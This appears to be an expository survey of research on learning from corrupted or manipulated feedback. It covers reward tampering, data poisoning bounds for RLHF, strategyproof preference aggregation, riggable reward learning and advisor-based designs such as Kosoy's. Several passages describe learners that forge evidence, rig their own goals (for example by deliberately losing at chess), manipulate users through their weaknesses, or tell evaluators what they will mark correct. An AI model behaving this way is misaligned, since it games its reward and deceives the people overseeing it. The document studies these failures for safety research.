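*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) requires no limit on the number of corrupt states. It assumes that corruption shifts every answer given in a state by the same amount, whatever the question. The learner takes one action and asks a person's opinion of another, drawn independently from the same policy. Suppose tidying deserves an approval of 3 and tampering an approval of 1, and tampering adds 10 to the next answer. A learner that always asks about the action it has just taken observes 3 for tidying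 and 11 for tampering. A learner that asks independently, and tampers half the time, receives an average bonus of 5 on both questions. On average it observes 8 for tidying and 6 for tampering, which preserves the true difference of 2.

Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption too strong for many real settings, because some actions could raise their own scores when the learner asks about them. Someone forging preferences to get a car park would do the same, since they have no reason to inflate every option equally.

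Even when the signal is completely truthful, no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can be certain to produce a system that reports what it believes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, for systems trained to answer questions about things the trainers cannot observe directly. Such a system might instead learn to give whatever answer the evaluators would mark as correct. If every evaluation during training is correct, both kinds of system can give the same answers and earn the same marks. Their answers would differ later, for example when an instrument that the evaluators rely on jams and the second kind of system begins to report what the jammed instrument shows.

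## How much of a record may be false before inference fails

To find out how many false records a learner can tolerate when honest people disagree, statisticians usually assume that an attacker can add or change a fixed share of the records in any way, and that the learner isn't told which ones. They then work out how far the learner's conclusion can be from the truth.

### The symmetry at one half

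Suppose 100 residents of the town post about the empty site, 70 in favour of the park and 30 in favour of the car park. An attacker adds 100 forged posts, 30 for the park and 70 for the car park, so the learner receives 100 posts for each. Now suppose residents prefer the car park by 70 to 30, and the attacker forges 70 posts for the park and 30 for the car park. The learner receives the same 200 posts, so no method can reliably infer the residents' preference in both cases.

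*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) argues for numerical data that if half of a dataset is fake, the fake half can have the same distribution as the real half but with a different mean. Richer records don't help, because an attacker who writes half of them can copy the writing styles and internal consistency of the genuine ones. The dataset then contains two coherent populations, and a learner cannot tell from the data which one is real.

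No learner can tolerate more than half of the record being false. An attacker needs fewer false posts when the genuine posts disagree. Suppose that a share $p$ of genuine posts match the majority's wish. An attacker who adds posts for the other side produces a tie when forged posts make up $(2p-1)/(2p)$ of the total. An attacker who can alter existing posts needs to change only a share $p - 1/2$ of them to produce the same tie.

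| Genuine posts that match the majority's wish | False share that produces a tie, adding posts | False share that produces a tie, altering posts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 44% | 40% |
| 70% | 29% | 20% |
| 55% | 9% | 5% |

At a tie, the learner can't tell which side the residents are on, as with the 200 posts, because it would see the same even split either way. An attacker therefore needs to falsify only a small share of the record to swing a close question.

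### Robust learning below one half

A simple robust method is to take the median instead of the average. If 90 residents ask for about 40 parking spaces and ten forged posts ask for a million, the average request is about 100,000, but the median is still about 40. Records that cover many issues at once need more elaborate methods. Charikar and colleagues show that when more than half of the records are genuine, a learner can estimate the genuine average to within a constant multiple of $\sigma$, where $\sigma$ bounds the spread of the genuine records in any direction. This error bound does not grow with the number of issues.

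Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, study RLHF on a fixed dataset of comparisons. Each record contains two trajectories (sequences of states and actions, such as two attempts at a task) and a label showing which one a person preferred. The attacker sees the whole dataset and can then change the trajectories and labels in up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the records. The learner assumes reward is a weighted sum of known features and has to estimate the weights.

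The learner starts by fitting the weights with trimmed maximum likelihood, which ignores the share $\varepsilon$ of records that fit worst. In each round, it ranks all the records by how well the current weights explain them, drops the worst, and refits the weights to the rest. It stops when another round barely improves the fit. If the attacker may have changed trajectories too, the learner rescales the features and filters out extreme values before fitting.

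The learner then forms a confidence set, which contains all weights that explain the file nearly as well as the fitted ones. The paper allows a shortfall in fit of

$$\zeta = 6\varepsilon H\sqrt{d} + \frac{2d}{N}\log\frac{HN}{\delta}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in a trajectory, $d$ the number of features, $N$ the number of records and $\delta$ the accepted chance of failure. More data shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged, so the learner stays uncertain however large the file becomes.

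Finally, the learner chooses a policy pessimistically. It scores each policy against a reference policy, using the weights in the confidence set that make the policy look worst, and picks the one with the highest score. A policy that looks good only if a few doubtful records are genuine will score badly.

This protection depends on coverage, meaning how well the comparisons in the file vary along the features that matter. Suppose a file holds 10,000 comparisons of town plans, and the plans differ in wheelchair access in only 100 of them. An attacker who controls 1% of the file can rewrite all 100. The false share is then 1% overall but 100% on that feature, far beyond the one-half limit. Mandal and colleagues' strongest result therefore requires the coverage coefficient, which measures variation in the least-covered direction, to be at least five times $\varepsilon$.

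The table shows how the loss of reward grows with $\varepsilon$ under three coverage conditions. The numbers leave out all other factors, so they are useful only for comparing the rows.

| What the comparisons must cover | Growth of the loss | At $\varepsilon$ = 1% | At $\varepsilon$ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction in feature space | about $\varepsilon$ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| The directions that the target policy uses, with an extra limit on its average features | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
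| The directions that the target policy uses | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.32 | 0.1 |

The factors omitted from the table are large. In the middle row, the loss is at most of order $H^2 d^{3/2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. With ten steps, 100 features and all other constants set to one, this bound is 10,000 when 1% of the records are false, although the total reward in the model cannot exceed 100. The bound falls below 100 only when fewer than about one record in a million is false. These are upper limits, and a real attack might do far less harm. Mandal and colleagues tested their methods only in preliminary gridworld simulations and left language models to future work, so poisoning rates measured in language models are separate evidence.

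An attacker who can change labels but not trajectories is easier to resist. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) improves the bottom row from $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for this case, with a simpler algorithm. Its limits also contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. An earlier version of Mandal and colleagues' result lacked this factor, which Zhou and colleagues traced to an error in the proof. The July 2026 version of Mandal and colleagues' paper includes an exponential factor.

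The Bradley-Terry formula explains this factor. If two answers are equally good, flipping 1% of the labels moves the estimated reward gap from 0 to about 0.04. If the true gap is 5, people choose the better answer 99.3% of the time. Flipping 1% of the labels lowers this to 98.3%, and the estimated gap falls from 5 to about 4.1. The same number of false labels shifts the estimate over twenty times as much in the second case because people so rarely chose the worse answer.

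Zhou and colleagues also compare RLHF with DPO by reducing both to the same estimation problem. A pessimistic version of RLHF needs data that cover the policy it is meant to match. Standard DPO does not estimate uncertainty and so cannot be pessimistic. It therefore needs data that cover every policy it might produce, which is usually a much stronger requirement.

Privacy measures can make an attack worse. Some systems flip each label at random with a known probability before storing it, so that no stored label reveals what a person chose. The learner corrects for this by giving each label more weight. If the attacker changes labels after the random flips, the learner also gives the false labels more weight. At a privacy setting that keeps 73% of labels unchanged, this multiplies the corruption term by about 2.2. The extra factor disappears if the attacker acts before the flips. A platform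 that randomises labels on users' phones and then stores them on a badly defended server is therefore exposed to the more damaging attack.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, extend the theory to several agents that affect one another, such as self-driving cars. They again find a loss of about $\varepsilon$ when the data cover everything and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ when the data cover only an equilibrium and each agent's possible departures from it. No method can make the loss grow more slowly than in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Two of their three algorithms would take too long to run, and all three assume that less than half of the data is false.

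### A short list when most records are false

If most records are false, the learner can't identify the true answer, but it can often narrow the possibilities. In list-decodable learning, an algorithm returns a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate. If a share $\alpha$ of the records is genuine, the dataset has room for at most $1/\alpha$ separate groups of that size. When 10% are genuine, for example, an attacker can build at most nine equally large false groups. Forged records either differ enough from the genuine ones to form their own clusters or resemble them so closely that they shift the answer only a little. Charikar and colleagues prove that the best candidate for an average is within about $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$ of the truth, where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the genuine records. This is roughly three times $\sigma$ when 10% are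 genuine.

The learner must then choose from the list. In semi-verified learning, it can use a few verified records, which are known to come from the right population. Charikar and colleagues expect that choosing among $m$ candidates takes on the order of $\log m$ verified records, so going from ten candidates to a thousand would only triple the number needed.

The 200 posts in the town gave two candidate populations. If the operator asks randomly chosen residents by a trusted route and takes the majority answer, 15 answers will identify the right population 95% of the time, and 25 answers will do so 98% of the time. The number of answers needed would be the same if each population had a million posts. For a single yes-or-no question, however, the archive adds nothing to the trusted answers. It becomes useful when it covers hundreds of questions, because trusted answers to a few of them identify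 the right population, whose records then supply the remaining answers.

### Ratings from a mostly dishonest crowd

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) applies this approach to crowdsourcing. A manager wants to find the best items in a large collection, such as the best reviews or student essays. Each worker rates a random selection, and only a share $\alpha$ of the workers is reliable. The others may collude and may know exactly how the reliable workers behave.

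If fewer than half of the workers are reliable, the manager must rate some items too. Otherwise the dishonest workers could copy the reliable workers' pattern of ratings but give the high ratings to different items. The two groups would look equally consistent, and nobody could tell them apart without an outside judgement.

The algorithm looks for large groups of workers whose ratings fit a shared ranking. Two workers will rarely have rated the same items, so the algorithm has to estimate the missing ratings from the structure of the whole table. It also limits how many items each worker can count as good. Without this limit, a spammer who gave top marks to half of all items would have more influence than an honest worker who gave them to a tenth. The algorithm then uses the manager's own ratings to decide which group to trust. The manager rates items after the workers have finished, so dishonest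 workers cannot tailor their ratings to the check.

Suppose the manager wants the best share $\beta$ of the items and will accept an average quality up to $\eta$ below the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. The manager must then rate about $\log(1/\alpha\beta\eta)/(\beta\eta^2)$ items, and each worker about $1/(\beta\alpha^3\eta^4)$. Neither number depends on the size of the collection. If $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\eta$ are all 0.2 and the constants omitted from these formulas are one, the manager rates about 600 items and each worker about 390,000. Steinhardt and colleagues think the number of ratings per worker could probably be lower, but the manager's number is already close to the minimum.

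The method requires only that honest workers make independent errors and rank items roughly as the manager would. Some may rate more harshly than others, and a worker who gives the manager's verdict on a yes-or-no question only 60% of the time still counts as reliable.

*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) uses trusted answers to remove dishonest workers. Suppose that 80% of workers are dishonest and the honest 20% make mistakes 1% of the time. At most 80.2% of the answers to any question can then be wrong, so an answer shared by more than 80.2% of the crowd must be right. When agreement is lower, the learner gets the answer from a trusted expert and drops the workers who answered wrongly, so the dishonest workers must either answer correctly or lose members. The learner needs only a fixed number of expert answers, however large its dataset. The proof requires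 honest workers to err less often than $\alpha/16$, or 1.25% of the time here. That may be realistic for factual questions, but the town's residents matched the majority's wish only 70% of the time, which is too often wrong for the proof to apply.

### Recovering the preferences of a small group

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, consider market research in which each customer judges a few products and the data do not record which customers were students. To learn what students like, a company can later hire some students to judge a small random selection of the products. It can then combine their answers with the old data to recover students' preferences about nearly all the products, even if the other customers gave answers designed to mislead it.

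Suppose each customer judged $r$ products and a student's answer differs from the shared student view with probability $p$. Recovery is possible if students make up more than $1/(2-2p)^r$ of the customers. If each customer judged ten products and students' answers never differ from the shared view, this threshold is 1 in 1,024. It rises to about 1 in 357 if they differ 10% of the time, and to about 1 in 29 if they differ 30% of the time. At the threshold, the other customers can make every combination of answers equally common, so that the data contain no information about students.

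To see why the method works, consider customers who each judged two products, giving one of four possible pairs of verdicts. If more than a quarter of the customers are students who answer without error, the students' true pair must make up more than a quarter of the answers, so the company can rule out any pair that does not. Suppose that, for every two products, only "like both" and "dislike both" remain. Students must then like everything or dislike everything, and the company can find out which by hiring one student to judge one product.

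The main obstacle is the amount of data required. The number of customers must grow roughly as the number of products to the power $r$, where $r$ is the number of products each customer judges. With 1,000 products, the method needs about a million customers if each judges two products, and about $10^{30}$ if each judges ten. The figure of 1 in 1,024 is therefore out of reach for a catalogue of that size. A realistic version could isolate only groups that make up more than about a quarter of the customers.

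### How many trusted answers are enough

Until recently, every method for list-decodable learning left a sizeable error even in its best candidate. When 1% of the records are genuine, the error in estimating an average was at least of the order of two standard deviations, and no list of moderate length can avoid this. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that a longer list can contain a candidate as accurate as the learner likes. They assume that genuine records follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one on each issue. To get within a distance $\eta$ of the truth, the list needs a length of about

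$$L = \exp\!\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\eta^2}\right)$$

up to a constant in the exponent, and no method can do with substantially fewer candidates. Choosing from the list takes about $\log L/\eta^2$ trusted records.

Without an archive, a learner would need about $d/\eta^2$ trusted records to estimate an average over $d$ issues with the same accuracy. The archive therefore reduces the number of trusted records only if $d$ is larger than $\log L$. Suppose that a quarter of the archive is genuine, each record gives one person's position on 1,000 issues, and all hidden constants are one. For an error of 0.5, the learner needs about 31 trusted records with the archive and 4,000 without it. For an error of 0.1, it needs about 19,000 with the archive and 100,000 without it. The archive thus reduces the number by a much larger factor when a rough estimate is enough. Chen and colleagues' algorithm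 also needs an archive whose size grows exponentially with the length of the list, so for now the result shows only what is possible in principle.

The table gives the number of trusted answers that each method needs, ignoring constant factors and holding the accepted chance of failure fixed.

| Task | Trusted answers needed | Worked out by |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among $m$ candidate answers | $\log m$ | Charikar and colleagues |
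| Find the best share $\beta$ of items, to within $\eta$ in average quality | $\log(1/\alpha\beta\eta)/(\beta\eta^2)$ | Steinhardt and colleagues |
| Recover a group's view of all but a share $\eta$ of items, from people who each judged $r$ | $r\log(1/\eta)/\eta$ | Meister and Valiant |
| Learn a rule for labelling items, with a mostly dishonest crowd | a constant that depends on $\alpha$ | Zeng and Shen |
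| Estimate an average position to within $\eta$ | $\log^2(1/\alpha)/\eta^4$ | Chen and colleagues |

None of these numbers grows with the size of the archive, which is the formal case for adding direct queries to a stream. If an attacker doubles the number of forged records, $\alpha$ falls, but the number of trusted answers needed rises slowly or not at all. A learner that relies on the stream alone fails once half the records are forged. Meister and Valiant's third row gives about 120 trusted answers when customers judged two products each and the company accepts errors on 5% of products. Their fast algorithm needs about 320.

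All of these results assume that the trusted answers are genuine and come from the population the learner cares about. If the operator can reach only residents who own cars, their answers may lead the learner to select the wrong candidate from the list and so adopt that candidate's conclusions on every other issue too.

### Participants who misreport

The methods above divide records into honest and false ones. Genuine participants don't fit this division well, because each may answer honestly or not depending on what they stand to gain. A strategyproof training method would remove the reason to lie. The exact definition in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* requires that labelling by their true reward function bring a labeller at least as much expected benefit as labelling by any other, whatever the other labellers report.

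Adding up reported benefits fails this test. In an example adapted from the paper, Ann cares only about quiet and Bob only about parking. Plan A gives each of them a benefit of 0.5, while plan B gives Ann 0.75 and Bob nothing. If both are honest, plan A wins by 1 to 0.75. But if Ann claims to dislike parking as strongly as she likes quiet, her reported benefit from plan A falls to zero and plan B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Ann can do more damage by exaggerating her views on a feature that nobody really cares about. The paper uses this strategy to construct the case in which one strategic labeller destroys almost all the benefit.

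A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting their preferences. With $k$ labellers, any such method delivers at most $1/k$ of the best possible total benefit in the worst case, even with unlimited data. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one labeller goes badly when all the others want the opposite, and using a fixed pair of options goes badly when both are nearly worthless to everyone.

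The paper avoids this result by restricting the problem to systems that can adjust each feature of their behaviour independently. The designer can then set each feature's weight to the median of the labellers' weights. Suppose that five residents give parking weights of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8. The resident at 6 would like the town to care more about parking, but reporting 100 leaves the median at 3, and reporting less than 3 would lower it. If the designer used the average instead, reporting 100 would raise the weight from 4 to 22.8. Ann's trick worked because the town had only two plans, and neither let it adjust quiet and parking separately.

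The learner has to estimate each labeller's weights from a limited number of comparisons, and errors in these estimates can create small incentives to lie. The paper's method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, fits each labeller's weights separately and puts a confidence set around them. It then takes the median of every combination of plausible weights and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across these medians. If each labeller judges $n$ comparisons over $d$ features, no labeller can gain more by lying than about $\sqrt{d/n}$ times a factor that depends on how well their comparisons cover every possible policy. The comparisons need to cover every policy, not only the best one, because a lie could push the learner towards any of them.

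The total benefit falls short of the best possible by at most about

$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$$

again leaving out coverage. The first term shrinks as more labellers take part, but the second grows unless each of them judges many more comparisons. The two terms are equal when $n = k^3$, so with 100 labellers each would have to judge a million comparisons. The first term also depends on the median being close to the average. If 40 people out of 100 badly need wheelchair ramps and the other 60 are indifferent, the median weight on ramps is zero.

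Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set estimation aside and ask which ways of combining known reports are strategyproof. They show that every such method amounts to offering each participant a menu of possible system behaviours, determined by the other participants' reports, and choosing the one the participant likes best. Participants cannot add to their own menus by lying, so they gain nothing from it.

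One qualifying method is to hold a separate vote on each choice the system will face. Exaggerating doesn't help, because a vote records only which option a person prefers. Another method, random dictatorship, picks one participant by lot and follows that person's wishes. Both methods also choose the best option whenever everyone has the same preferences. They don't contradict the $1/k$ result, because they can still produce a low total benefit. For example, if two residents slightly prefer the car park and a third would suffer badly from it, a vote selects the car park.

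Strategyproofness does not protect against fake participants, because its definition assumes a fixed set of labellers who can each change only their own report. The resident who could not move the median by reporting 100 could easily do so by opening four more accounts.

### Users who steer their recommendations

Ordinary users also change their behaviour to influence a learner. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a music player built for the study. The researchers recruited 750 people online and analysed the results of 657, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extremely unusual ways. Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them.

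The researchers told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's taste in music. Before the second session, they also told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. A third group was told neither. In fact, the player selected songs at random throughout, so differences between the groups could not come from differences in the algorithm's recommendations.

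Participants who believed that likes and dislikes mattered most gave 11.7 of them on average, compared with 6.4 for those who believed listening time mattered most. Expecting personal recommendations led participants to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, and to make 3.0 more quick skips and 6.9 more other clicks on the player's controls. Average listening time did not differ significantly between the groups given different information about the algorithm, and there was only weak evidence that people varied their listening time more when they thought it counted.

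Participants might have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that the instructions never mentioned the player's other controls, yet people expecting recommendations used them more. Those people may also have found the task more interesting, which would produce some of the same extra clicks without any plan to influence the algorithm. Deliberate steering is more plausible given the survey after the experiment, in which nearly half of the participants said they steered algorithms in daily life. Some ignored songs they liked to avoid hearing too many similar ones, and others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

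Many of these users are trying to help the system serve them better, and none of them are forgers or hostile labellers. Their behaviour still misleads a learner that treats each click as a direct sign of enjoyment. If every adjusted click counted as a false record, the false share could be far higher than the small $\varepsilon$ at which the robust guarantees are useful. The adjustments also depend on what users believe about the algorithm, so they may all change when a platform announces a new one. Clicks collected under the old algorithm may then poorly predict what the same people will do under the new one.

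## Arguments about learners that interfere with their own evidence

The music listeners changed their clicks to influence what an algorithm would conclude about them. A learner can similarly influence the conclusions it will later act on if its actions affect the people, sensors or files that supply its evidence. Researchers disagree about when a learner would have a reason to do this.

### When a learner gains by corrupting its channel

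The basic argument is that a learner gains nothing by corrupting its channel, provided it treats the channel only as evidence. Suppose the town's system must build either the park or the car park, and earns a reward of 1 if it builds what most residents want. It starts with even odds and can survey one resident, whose answer matches the majority's wish with probability 0.7. If it runs the survey honestly and follows the answer, its expected reward is 0.7. If it forges the answer, its expected reward stays at 0.5, because the forgery doesn't change what the residents want and the system, knowing the answer is forged, learns nothing from it.

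A general property of Bayesian learning supports the argument. For any action a Bayesian learner considers, the average of the beliefs it expects to hold afterwards equals its current belief. So although it can choose actions from which it will learn more or less, it can't choose one that it expects to push its beliefs towards the car park.

The designers could instead let the final record determine the goal. The system then earns 10 for building a car park if the record favours the car park, and 1 for building a park if the record favours the park. If both outcomes are equally likely without interference, the system expects to earn 5.5. It can guarantee 10 by forging posts in favour of the car park, so it has an incentive to do so.

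*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in learners that try to maximise their reward function while still learning it. It mentions an algorithm that nominally asks a user for a secret password and earns an indirect reward when the user enters it correctly, so the algorithm has an incentive to tell the user the password.

A wrong model of the channel can also lead to interference, even when the goal is a fact about the residents. If the town's system wrongly attributes every post from one neighbourhood to an attacker, it will expect deleting those posts to improve its evidence. The robot that misread its supervisor in the hall made a related mistake, although it had no incentive to deceive itself.

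### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues describe a learning process by the probability it gives to each reward function $R$ after each complete history $h$, meaning everything the learner did and observed from start to finish. The process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment $\mu$, which the learner cannot choose:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

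The learner's actions can affect how much it finds out about $\mu$, but they have no effect on which reward function goes with $\mu$.

A weaker condition concerns only the average outcome. A process is unriggable if the average reward function that the learner expects to end up with,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R,$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$ it could follow, both at the start and from any later point. If some policy changes this average, the process is riggable.

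In the paper's main example, a child choosing between banking and medicine adopts whichever career the first parent asked recommends. Banking is easier to succeed in, so a child who adopts the banker's reward function gets a reward of 10, compared with 1 for the doctor's. Whether the child can rig the outcome depends on what the parents would say.

| What the child believes about the parents | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of process |
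|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the last row, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. Asking the mother gives a reward of 10 and asking the father gives 1, so the child asks the mother. Suppose asking her also lowers the reward by 1, whichever reward function the child adopts. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. But asking her is now the worse choice under either reward function. The banker's gives 9 for asking the mother and 10 for asking the father, and the doctor's gives 0 and 1.

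Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learner with an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss under every reward function it might adopt. They also prove that any riggable process would lead to such a loss if its reward functions were swapped in a suitable way.

In the middle row, the child can't make either answer more likely by choosing which parent to ask, because each parent is equally likely to say banker or doctor. But the choice still influences the goal. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father doctor. The child would become certain that banking is right after asking the mother, or that medicine is right after asking the father, and no single fact about that world could justify both certainties.

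Influence of this kind can do serious damage. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether a learner plays chess as white or black, and the learner normally earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions so that it earns the reward if its own side loses. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the learner makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

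Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened without the learner. In their example, a learner must maximise a reward function written in an envelope. If the instruction refers to what someone wrote there an hour ago, the learner cannot influence its goal. If it refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the learner can write its own goal. But if it refers to what the envelope *would* have contained in an hour had nobody switched the learner on, the learner gains nothing by writing in it.

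The test of the remedy used a grid of twelve squares that held some money, a stethoscope and the two parents, with the father closer to the starting point. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The standard learner gave the two careers equal weight until it heard an answer, then adopted that first answer. The counterfactual learner took the right career to be the one the mother would recommend, whether or not it asked her. The table shows the reward each learner's best policy earned.

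| What the learner expects | Standard learner, by its own reckoning | Standard learner, judged by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard learner walks to the mother to get an answer it already knows. In the second, it avoids both parents and takes the money, because hearing the answer "doctor" would remove the half-weight it still gives to banking. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, and the mother would have disagreed with him half the time.

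The remedy requires designers to decide many things in advance, such as whose answer counts and what "asking a parent" means physically. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to correct a goal later may therefore have to accept that the learner will have some incentive to interfere with its own evidence.

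Neither property protects a learner from outsiders. If someone bribes both parents to say "banker" before the child asks, the child learns the bribed answer through a process the child could not influence.

### Learning only from recorded data

One simple proposal is to confine the learner to existing material, such as books, films, legal codes and datasets of ethical judgements, so that it does not experiment on people. A learner that experimented on people to find out what they value would need to have already learned which experiments they would object to. Otherwise, it might hurt people to see how they react, or push them towards simpler values that are easier to learn and satisfy.

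The people recorded in a finished archive acted before the learner existed, so the learner cannot threaten or flatter them into acting differently. But the learner's goal has to refer to what the archive originally contained. If it refers to whatever the archive contains the next time the learner reads it, the learner can still gain by editing the archive.

The proposal assumes that the archive is genuine and covers the situations the learner will meet. If an outsider poisons the archive, the learner cannot ask anyone for the trusted answers that would expose the forgery. It also cannot ask about gaps, such as the missing mechanical dolls in Soares's example.

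A two-stage version tries to deal with the gaps by having the learner study the archive first and interact with people only once it knows enough to avoid harming them. Supporters expect the first stage to prevent most serious harm in the second, but this is a guess about how well values learned from text would carry over to real people. Interacting with people also lets the learner influence its evidence again, so its goal must remain uninfluenceable during the second stage.

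A learner can also infer people's weaknesses from an archive of their behaviour. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulates a recommender that picks one video a day from 1,000, aiming to get a user to watch it to the end. Users were more likely to finish a video if it suited their preferences or used tricks that worked on them, such as cliffhangers. When the recommender had information about both the preferences and the weaknesses, users finished 77% of its videos, but watching each one left them about 2.4 points worse off on average than doing something else. When it always chose the video the user would prefer, users finished 46% but were about 3 points better off.

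Recommenders that started with less knowledge learned the rest from what users watched, and their effect on users drifted towards the same loss of 2.4. The users in this simulation are artificial, so the numbers only illustrate a mechanism. The mechanism matters for the archive proposal because, even if keeping the archive out of a learner's reach stops it from interfering with its evidence while learning, it could still use what it learned to manipulate people afterwards.

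### Delegating to an advisor

Other designs keep a live person involved and try to give the learner a reason to protect that person. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Vanessa Kosoy proposes a learner that can let an advisor choose its next action at any time. The advisor knows the environment and the reward function, but the learner starts out knowing neither. The design is a special case of CIRL, and the learner learns about the goal by watching which actions the advisor chooses.

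The learner keeps a list of hypotheses about the world and the goal. Before each step, it estimates how much it could lose over the long run by acting on its own. If the loss is small under every hypothesis it still takes seriously, it acts. Otherwise, it delegates to an advisor. For example, an untried action might cut the cable that carries the advisor's choices. As long as the learner takes that possibility seriously, it leaves the decision to the advisor, who knows not to cut the cable. Each choice the advisor makes rules out some hypotheses, so the learner needs less help over time.

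Over a planning horizon of $t$ steps, the learner delegates at most about $t^{2/3}$ times. Ignoring constant factors, that is 100 times in a thousand steps, or 10,000 times in a million. The advisor can make mistakes, and the total loss is about $t^{2/3}/\beta$, where $\beta$ measures the advisor's reliability. The loss therefore vanishes over long horizons only if $\beta$ grows faster than $t^{2/3}$. Kosoy proves that, under these conditions, the learner eventually obtains nearly all the value available if one of its hypotheses is true.

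The model includes states that Kosoy calls corrupt, in which the advisor's actions stop being a useful signal. The learner might have sabotaged the channel or manipulated the advisor, or someone else might have taken the advisor's place. The guarantee holds if some policy can avoid corruption for a long time while obtaining most of the value. It therefore covers a learner that would corrupt its own channel by a careless action, but not an outsider who will replace the advisor early on no matter what the learner does.

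The proof also requires an advisor who is extremely averse to corruption and behaves as if the learner would do the worst possible thing once corruption occurs. Kosoy considers this assumption much too strong, because by then the learner may know enough to notice the corruption and continue without the advisor.

A reader of the post asked how an imperfect advisor could keep the learner out of traps, or irreversible mistakes. Kosoy accepted that the advisor might fall into one. The condition on $\beta$ keeps the expected loss from such errors small, but it requires a more reliable advisor as the horizon grows.

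Another difficulty is that real advisors do not know the true environment. Kosoy shows that if the advisor has only beliefs about it, and the learner rightly regards those beliefs as well calibrated, the learner does about as well as anyone could with those beliefs. The learner also inherits the advisor's blind spots. An advisor who doesn't realise that a message is manipulative can't teach the learner to avoid sending it. Later designs in the same line of work require less of the advisor. One requires only that the advisor sometimes take the best action and never enter a trap.

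### Inferring the goal without a channel

Kosoy's PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance) goes further and removes the channel through which a person tells the machine what to do. The machine builds a physical model of the world, uses it to look for the person who created the machine, and infers that person's goal from their actions.

The model covers which computations are running as well as where physical objects are. To test whether a particular program is running, the machine compares how the world would be if the program produced a 0 with how it would be if the program produced a 1. If, for example, a robot would turn left in one case and right in the other, the world contains that program. The same test applies to people, because their decisions also affect the world.

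For each program, the machine searches for the goal that the program's actions serve best, with a penalty for complicated goals. Suppose a shopper takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a mixed basket. The goal "take red things" fits these choices as well as a goal that lists the four items in order, and it is much simpler. The machine also measures how capable an agent is by how few other policies would serve its goal equally well.

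The machine then has to work out which agent is the user. The candidates are its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing. These include the engineer who pressed the start button, but also a cat that could have chewed through the power cable. The machine looks for the precursor in closest causal contact with it. To do this, it estimates how much another agent's observations would reveal about its actions if it acted at random, and how soon. An engineer who sees every symbol on the screen almost at once is therefore in closer contact than a stranger in another country who sees only a few of them, much later.

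The machine infers the user's goal only from how the user behaved before the machine existed, and combines the goals of several users if necessary. It therefore has no messages to intercept and would gain nothing by manipulating the user later. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the user's earlier life is an envelope that the machine cannot reach. But the machine still learns about the past through sensors and records, so an outsider may be able to tamper with the evidence.

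PreDCA also has to separate people's goals from their irrationality. Gorman and Armstrong point out that many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. PreDCA relies on simplicity to choose between them. That works for the red fruit, but it could go wrong for the smoker who wishes to quit, since "wants to smoke" is a simpler explanation than "wants to quit and keeps giving in".

### Hypotheses that favour an attacker

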